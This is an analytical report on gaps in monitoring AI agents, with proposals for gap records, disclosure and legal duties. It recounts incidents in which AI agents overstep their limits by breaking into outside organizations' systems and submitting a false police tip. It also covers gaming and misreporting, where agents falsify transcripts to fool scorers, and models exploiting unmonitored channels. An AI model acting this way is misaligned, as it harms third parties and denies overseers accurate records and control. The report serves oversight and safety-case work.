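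| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert led responders to ExploitGym | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

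### Noticed but not stopped

Although the reasoning monitors were off, OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the break-in. On 27 June they identified the test and the message board. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff did act on 5 July by dealing with the software flaw, but they let the same kind of test start again two days later.

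The company with the coding agent can represent this by adding a factor to the earlier formula for the chance that somebody notices a harmful action. If $a$ is the chance that a person who sees the action stops it in time, then

$$P(\text{stopped in time}) = c \times s \times r \times a$$

In the earlier example, with 90% coverage, a person sees about 65% of harmful actions. If staff act in time on half of those, they stop 32% of all harmful actions. Complete coverage would raise this to 36%. With coverage still at 90%, acting in time on 90% of the cases they see would raise it to 58%.

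The two failures may be connected, though. An agent's reasoning can show why it took the actions that security tools detect on a network. METR found that agents recognized the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined it anyway. If the June alert had included reasoning like that, responders might have found it harder to dismiss. But they had already linked the activity to the test, so it isn't clear that seeing the reasoning would have changed their minds.

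OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests and set new rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule would have reversed the burden of proof on 27 June, because responders would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

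In a safety case, the unmonitored tests would raise doubts about the evidence, and the dismissed alert about the claim that staff respond to what they see. Extending the monitor addresses only the doubts about the evidence. To support the claim about staff, the company needs drills or a record of what staff did with past alerts.

### What a replay can show

OpenAI states that its current reasoning monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to the incident came about eight days after the breach began, so by OpenAI's account the current monitoring would have alerted the company at least nine days earlier.

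The claim takes up one sentence of a 38-page report, which doesn't describe the test behind it. Presumably staff replayed the incident by running the monitor on the stored transcripts and noting when it raised an alarm. If the monitor had missed the incident even when given the transcripts, OpenAI would have known it was inadequate. Passing the replay is weaker evidence that it was adequate, for several reasons.

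The monitor's designers may have already known what behavior it needed to catch. OpenAI acknowledges using hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at recognizing this kind of behavior, but doesn't say whether it did the same for the monitor in its claim. Suppose a good monitor would pass an unfamiliar replay 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. A reader who initially thought the monitor equally likely to be good or poor should be 75% confident that it is good after it passes. If staff had adjusted the monitor until it caught this incident, a good one might pass 99% of the time and a poor one 95%, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 51%.

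The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If there were 30,000 runs and the monitor paged staff for 0.5% of the harmless ones, staff would receive about 150 false pages. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 75 hours, and a page about a harmful run might be near the end of the queue.

Live monitoring is less reliable than a replay in other ways too. METR estimated that, during the same summer, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents skipped about a tenth of the traffic it should have read. A replay on stored files would not reproduce that fault. Paging the security team also doesn't necessarily stop the agents, as the June alert showed. Nor does the claim establish that the page would have come before the agents reached the internet, which they did about three days before the breach.

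The claim may be too modest in one respect, because it covers only the incident itself. Agents had been leaving messages and reaching the internet since May, and the current system might have caught that weeks earlier.

No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the claim. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from its investigation.

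Anthropic's replay of its own incidents had more mixed results. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors catch such behavior reliably, but that its new offline monitors, which read reasoning, would have missed one of the three incidents it studied in depth. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor wrongly treated this as true. Running a reasoning monitor on every test would close a coverage gap but would not fix this failure.

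A fairer replay would use a version of the monitor that staff had finalized before reading the transcripts, and mix in harmless runs. Developers could also test their monitors on one another's incidents. For example, OpenAI could run its monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published.

### How METR and Redwood recorded their own gaps

METR and Redwood also had to draw conclusions from incomplete records. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

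To estimate how much was missing from its transcripts, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and tried to find the action that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because of resets, so METR estimated that it had captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

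The method works because the message board and the transcripts are separate records, so one can reveal gaps in the other. It cannot detect a gap during which an agent posted nothing. The sample of 100 messages is also too small for a precise estimate. If the investigators had found 91 of them, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

Some transcripts contained false records because agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed several cases. Every case it found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler falsification that it had missed.

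OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts it read. These findings are hard to reconcile, though both could be right if the monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an existing log. Until OpenAI explains the difference, a safety case that relies on these transcripts should mention both findings.

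The investigators also could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. Because nobody could read so much text in six days, METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages. One initially overlooked a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, so METR warns that its descriptions of the agents' motives may be too charitable. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

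METR connects these limits to particular conclusions instead of leaving them in a general disclaimer. For example, it considers it unlikely that any agent had erased part of its own record by 13 July. It acknowledges that a reset could have wiped the evidence of a success, but remains fairly confident because agents on the message board kept trying to trigger such resets and failing. Readers can then judge whether that reason is good enough given the gap. Developers could record their monitoring gaps in the same way.

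Recording the gaps also helped to close one of them. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which overlapped with the first set, and METR substantially revised its report.

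One large gap remained, because OpenAI is the only source for what staff noticed and when. METR and OpenAI had agreed to cover 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July. None of their seven agreed questions concerned OpenAI's response.

### A false tip found ten weeks late

On 18 July, five days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. This went unnoticed for much longer than the attack had. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

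Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four types of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites, and Anthropic notified those agencies. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that the company's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials processed.

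Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. That fits the complaint from Philadelphia's police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The log existed throughout those ten weeks, so either no monitor checked the run in time, or one checked it and flagged nothing. The second is quite plausible. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, so a monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions might not have flagged the action.

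The delay did little harm because the tip went to spam and no detective acted on it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This limits the harm that unmonitored actions can cause while the company works to monitor more of them.

### How delay weakens a clean record

A safety case should compare the delay before staff respond with the time harm takes to become serious. OpenAI reports that its agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A promise to notice harmful actions "within a day" would have been too slow. The case should measure the delay from the harmful action until staff stop the agent, and show how much of it comes from waiting for the monitor, waiting for a reviewer, and deciding what to do. On 19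 July, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours from the alert to stop the first runs. That would have been fast enough against a 13-hour attack if the alert had come in the first few hours.

Delay also makes recent weeks appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. Insurers face a similar problem with accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim, which they call "incurred but not reported". An insurer that counted only the claims received so far would underestimate its costs.

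Suppose the company with the coding agent writes its safety case on 30 September and reports no harmful actions in the previous 13 weeks, during which the agent took 1.3 million actions. By the rule of three, the harm rate should be below about 2.3 per million actions. But if harmful actions take ten weeks to discover, the company could only have discovered those from the first three weeks. The clean record then covers only 300,000 actions, and the bound rises to 10 per million.

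More generally, if the agent took $n_w$ actions in week $w$, and $F(t)$ is the chance that a harmful action has come to light by the time it is $t$ weeks old, the number to use in the rule of three is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \sum_w n_w\,F(t_w)$$

where $t_w$ is the age of week $w$ when the company writes the case. If half of all harmful actions came to light immediately and the rest after ten weeks, the effective number would be 800,000, and the bound about 3.8 per million. Some harmful actions never come to light, so $F$ doesn't reach 100% however long the company waits.

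Estimating $F$ is difficult because a company knows the delays only for incidents it has found. For example, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified three incidents by the next day. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that its search had missed, and found a fourth incident from January. An estimate of typical delays made at the end of July would have left out this incident, which took about seven months to find.

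The company's claims should therefore state when the activity took place and how long that activity has had to come to light. The company could also wait before relying on evidence from the latest weeks, or plan to review those weeks again later.

### The records an investigator needs

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify three kinds of information that help explain an incident: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They recommend that developers keep this information and give it to investigators on request, because much of it, such as an agent's reasoning, never appears in public reports. Parts of this information were missing in the 2026 incidents.

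OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR had to reconstruct those times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Without a time for each action, a company can't calculate how long its staff took to notice an action. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator control over the system that stored the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board, but could not rule it out. Logs are better evidence if software copies them to a place the agent can't reach while the agent is working.

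Access to the model can change an investigation's conclusion. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after changing the evidence it saw. They found that making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behavior misaligned and regrets relying so heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs. METR could not run the same kind of test on OpenAI's research model. A developer can sensibly lock away a model that has just attacked another company and still let investigators run it in a secure setting.

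A company should also record what each run could access. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but it missed the January incident. Its next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. With a reliable list of the runs that had internet access, Anthropic could have started with those and searched far fewer transcripts.

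Staff decisions matter as much as the agent's log for claims about monitoring. Whoever advised on 27 June that the run could continue presumably had a reason. If the company with the coding agent records who saw each alert, what they concluded and why, it can later estimate how often its staff dismiss alerts they should have acted on.

### How much an incident proves

If a safety case claims that the sandbox will contain the agents, or that staff will stop any agent that escapes, one escape like the one at OpenAI is enough to refute the claim, without any estimate of how often escapes happen. For other companies with similar arrangements, the incident is a good reason to doubt their own claims, though it doesn't prove them false.

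Incidents also help show which test runs to monitor first. OpenAI found that the 198 tasks no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that can't monitor every run would do well to start with tasks that may be impossible.

How often such incidents happen is much harder to infer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search there were seven among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 because most of the added transcripts came from runs where such an incident was much less likely or even impossible.

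The total number of runs is clearer for the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often unmonitored activity elsewhere contains something harmful.

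Even counting incidents is difficult. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information and assigned one another work, so for estimating a failure rate they are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

Published lists are also limited to what somebody found and chose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. METR says it chose the cheating cases from its own tests because they were the most interesting in a quick review. Outsiders can't be relied on to report the rest. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the first two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected anything.

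A company that wants to know how often its own monitoring gaps matter has to examine the unmonitored activity, for example by having people review a random sample of its unread transcripts. An incident elsewhere is a good reason to do this, but it doesn't show what the company would find.

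## What a gap record should contain, who should see it and what the law requires

When the company with the coding agent finds activity that no monitor read, someone has to record it in a form that an assessor can still use a year later. No law or standard prescribes such a form. The one below is this reference's own proposal, based on safety-case methods, audit rules, inspections and incident investigations, and nobody has tried it on a real deployment.

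The closest official model for a gap record is the record of serious incidents required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which covers the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code promise to record when each serious incident started and ended, what led to it, which safeguards failed and how they responded. If they don't know an exact date, they give their best approximation, and if they lack other information, they record that they lack it. A gap record needs the same rule, because an empty field could mean either "none" or "nobody checked".

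### What goes into the record

A gap record should first describe the affected activity precisely enough for an engineer to find it, such as "runs that the night scheduler starts" rather than "some automated runs". It should then give the amount of affected activity, both as a count and as a share of a stated total, and identify the source of that total, which should be independent of the monitoring system.

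An assessor also needs to know what the agent could do during the gap, which the figures GovAI asked for don't cover. The record should list the agent's permissions, which can be checked, rather than guesses about what it probably did. It should also state whether transcripts exist for staff to review.

Recording the cause of a gap helps the company look for similar gaps. If engineers set up one server incorrectly from a template, every server built from that template may have the same fault. If a manager exempted a team from monitoring, the assessor should ask the manager why.

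The record needs to include the dates when the gap opened, closed and was discovered. The opening and closing dates show which past claims relied on monitoring that wasn't happening. The discovery date shows how long the company was wrong about its own coverage.

The record should also include who found the gap and how. Finding a gap in a routine check is some evidence that the check works, but an engineer noticing one by accident suggests that the company's checks missed it. Recording the finder's name also lets the company compare the gaps it found with those an outside evaluator found, and so estimate how many remain undiscovered.

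If the record lists other safeguards, it should specify which part of the gap each one covers and whether it was working at the time. The record should then quote the safety-case claim that the gap weakens. Without that claim, staff can file the record and leave the safety case unchanged.

The record should end with the decision, the reason for it and the person responsible. Charnock and colleagues want developers to make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing outside evaluators' findings, and a company can do the same for gaps it finds itself. The person responsible should also write down what would lead the company to reopen the decision.

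### A filled-in example

Suppose the company moves its agent's scheduled night runs to a new server and, seven weeks later, discovers that the monitor has not been reading them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Coding-agent runs that the night scheduler starts |
| Size | 18,000 of 1.5 million actions (1.2%), in 120 of 25,000 runs (0.5%), from server records |
| What the agent could do | Delete files on build servers and propose changes to three code repositories. No access to customer data (permissions checked 22 September) |
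| Transcripts | Stored for 110 runs. Server resets destroyed the other ten |
| Cause | Structural: the new server lacked the software that sends transcripts to the monitor. Nobody intended this |
| Dates | Opened 4 August, found 21 September, closed 24 September |
| Found by | An engineer, in the quarterly comparison of server records with monitor logs |
| Other safeguards | Staff review code changes before accepting them. Backups of the build servers go back 30 days |
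| Claim weakened | "Staff notice any harmful action by the agent within one day" |
| Decision | Withdraw the claim for 4 August to 24 September. Run the monitor on the 110 stored runs (done, nothing harmful found). Accept the ten lost runs as a residual doubt, with a 1 in 500 chance of undiscovered damage and a worst loss of $400,000 |
| Owner and review | Head of security. Reopen if scheduled runs gain new permissions or move to another server |

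The entries are more informative together than separately. The backups go back only 30 days and the gap went unnoticed for 48, so by 21 September staff could no longer restore anything the agent had deleted before 22 August. Readers could not have worked this out from a record without dates.

The expected loss from the ten lost runs is $800, which the company can probably accept. But the 110 clean runs can't support the estimate of 1 in 500, because the lost runs aren't a random sample. The head of security should ask for separate evidence, such as a comparison of the server's file lists before and after each lost run.

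### Publishing the record or keeping it secret

If the company publishes its safety case without its gap records, outsiders cannot test its claim that staff notice harmful actions within a day. Publishing the records also helps other developers, because an engineer who reads that a competitor's monitor skipped a certain kind of event can immediately check their own monitor for the same fault.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring firms to publish agent traces that show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would let outsiders judge the agents' behavior, but they can contain employees' conversations and customers' code. A published trace also doesn't show which other runs went unrecorded. A gap record covers those runs and reveals less private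 information.

The case for secrecy is that a public list of unmonitored channels could help an attacker who has taken control of an agent. The agent might also learn the list, because developers train models partly on text from the web. A gap published in March could be in the training data of a model that the company uses in the same channel by autumn. In Anthropic's tests, obvious differences between monitored and unmonitored situations helped Claude Opus 4 choose when to misbehave, and a public list could make such differences more obvious.

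This is a better argument for withholding details of structural gaps than of sampling gaps. If the company discloses that it reads a random 10% of actions, an agent learns that any single action will probably go unread, but it can't tell which ones will. If the company names an unmonitored channel, the agent knows where it can act without being monitored.

Secrecy can also make a gap last longer, because nobody outside the company is pressing for it to be closed. Suppose an unpublished gap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exploited each month, and publication raises this to 1 in 200. If the company takes six months to close a secret gap but one month to close a public one, the total risk is about 0.6% with secrecy and 0.5% with publication. If an inspector could make the company close the secret gap within a month, the risk would be 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but the comparison favors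 disclosing a gap privately to someone who can set a deadline, then publishing it once it is closed.

### Full records for inspectors and summaries for the public

Under this arrangement, inspectors, such as evaluators embedded in the company, would get the full record immediately. The public would get a summary. For the night runs, it might read:

> From 4 August to 24 September, our monitor did not read 18,000 of the coding agent's 1.5 million actions (1.2%). The agent could delete internal files but could not reach customer data. We later reviewed 110 of the 120 affected runs and found nothing harmful, but we have no complete record of the other ten. We no longer claim that staff would have noticed harm within a day during this period. We are withholding the cause until 31 December while we check other servers for the same fault.

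The company also has to keep the full version away from its own agents. If it stores gap records on an internal site that the coding agent can search, the agent can read about a gap while it is still open.

A company can hide something embarrassing by calling it a security risk. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so developers couldn't remove findings merely because they were unfavorable. The evaluators would also tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

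California and Illinois let developers redact the documents they publish, but require them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. The permitted reasons include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but not protecting the developer's reputation. The rule is useful, but a developer could still write "system name withheld for cybersecurity reasons" and conceal that the unmonitored system was its main product.

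A company could limit the problem by never redacting the count, the share, the dates or the worst that the agent could have done, since these reveal little about where an attacker should look. Redactions should also expire, because the security reason for them usually ends soon after the gap closes, though the company may want to hide an embarrassing gap for years. A company that wants to withhold a channel's name long after the repair should have to justify this to the inspector. Similarly, under the EU Code, a developer normally can't delay publication of outside evaluators' findings about a released model for more than 30 business days.

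### Candor can cost more than silence

A company that publishes its monitoring gaps gives critics and plaintiffs material that a silent competitor doesn't. The Next Web reports that after the Hugging Face incident, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. In a lawsuit, a record showing that a named manager knowingly accepted a gap could be very damaging.

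Keeping no record protects a company less than it might seem, because lawyers can also demand emails and server logs. A written reason may even help the company show that it took care. But this only slightly reassures a manager deciding whether to sign.

Suppose that disclosing a gap would cost the company $5 million in lost business, while being caught concealing it would cost $50 million. Concealment is then cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 10%, which may well be the case without outside inspectors. Regular inspections would raise that chance, and requiring the same record from every developer would keep honest companies from standing out for having gaps.

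Regulators could also make it less risky to be candid about gaps. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and lawmakers could apply the same principle to gap records. US aviation offers stronger protection. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential program run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

State law may currently give companies a slight reason not to publish coverage figures. California and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company could break this rule by publishing a wrong coverage figure, but if it publishes nothing about coverage, there is no statement to challenge. Both states exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect a company that made an honest mistake.

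### Meeting a coverage target with easy traffic

A regulator who required a minimum coverage figure could make monitoring worse. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a month. Of these, 900,000 only read files and are cheap to monitor. The other 100,000 change live systems, have long transcripts that are expensive to monitor, and account for 95% of the harm. The company could meet a 90% target by reading all the cheap actions and none of the others:

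| Plan | Coverage | Share of harm that the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file-reading action and no changes | 90% | 5% |
| Read every change and a random 10% of the rest | 19% | 95.5% |

The second plan is far better but would miss the target. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly warned software testers against using code coverage as a goal.

Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the record without setting a minimum percentage, and by asking for separate figures according to what the agent could do. Under the first plan, a company would then report 0% coverage of live changes, so the overall 90% would not reassure readers.

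Companies could still label risky actions as safe, so inspectors need to check the labels. If 2% of the actions labeled safe are actually risky, an inspector who reads 200 of them at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one risky action. This check takes little work, and the company can't choose which actions the inspector sees.

With no minimum, a company could report poor coverage every year without breaking a rule. Its safety case would have to make weaker claims as a result, but that matters only if someone with the authority to block the deployment reads it.

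### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU Code and the California and Illinois laws don't explicitly require developers to report monitoring coverage or list its gaps, but each contains a more general duty that might require a developer to disclose a gap.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, but the EU can enforce the law behind it | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
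| Where a gap might appear | Description of each safeguard's limitations | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same kind of summaries, and a yearly audit |
| Who sees the most | EU regulators, who get an unredacted report | State officials, who get confidential summaries | The auditor, who sees unredacted material |
| Models used only internally | Disputed | Covered, except by the public reports on new models | Covered, except by the public reports on new models |

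The EU Code comes closest to requiring a gap record. A developer that signs it promises to give the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, a report on each of its most capable models by the time it places the model on the market. The report must describe every safety measure and its limitations. If a developer relies on monitoring to keep the risk acceptable, a known structural gap in that monitoring is surely a limitation, although the Code doesn't mention coverage or require a percentage.

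The report must also explain why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. A company could write that its case fails if coverage of live changes drops below 95%. Under the Code, such a drop would then be grounds for updating the report. The Code also requires a safety margin in case safeguards are less effective than expected, but gives no formula for how much a gap should add to it.

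The public gets at most a summary. Signatories publish one only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove information that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. This is roughly the arrangement in which inspectors see full records and everyone else sees summaries, except that nothing requires the full version to include coverage figures.

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

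The AI Office has begun to use its powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays news reports that the Office asked both companies for information after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. The Office had reportedly found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Its questions cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The answers could include coverage figures, but the public may never see them.

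### Quarterly summaries and yearly audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

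A developer could put its gap records in these summaries, but SB 53 doesn't specify what the summaries must contain. They are also exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider can't find out whether a developer mentioned a gap. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same pattern but also requires an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the third state with such a law after California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to send internal-use summaries has no separate start date, so it appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

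Each year, the auditor will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on risk management and reporting, and will assess its internal controls. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

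How much an audit reveals about monitoring will depend partly on what the developer has promised. If its framework commits it to reading 95% of live changes, the auditor can test that figure, and breaking the commitment could cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", as a cautious lawyer would probably recommend, the auditor has no number to test.

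The auditor may still find a gap while assessing the developer's controls, and could include it in the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Even state officials are entitled only to a redacted version, so Illinois relies much more on the auditor than the EU does.

### Models that a developer never releases

Coverage gaps are especially important in internal deployment, where a developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, or never release it. California and Illinois define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so keeping a model in-house doesn't take it outside the law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 recognizes the risk from models that only employees use. But a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it makes that model available to others, so it could use a powerful model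 internally for a year without publishing one.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that were never put on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on the market, so The Next Web questions whether EU reporting duties apply to it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

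The answer may depend on what the model is used for. Recital 97, which helps interpret the Act, exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that summarizes staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes the code for a commercial product might not.

An internal version of a released model is a clearer case, because the Code counts a model's most advanced versions, and those with few safeguards, as part of the same model. A developer that sells one version and gives its engineers a less restricted one should therefore describe the limitations of its monitoring for both.

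Even where the state laws clearly apply, many gaps would be too minor to matter under them. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If a monitor missed a night run, and the worst possible loss was $400,000, that loss would be far below the threshold. Discovering the gap would also not count as a reportable safety incident, since the states' definitions require actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The company would still have to record the gap for its own safety case.
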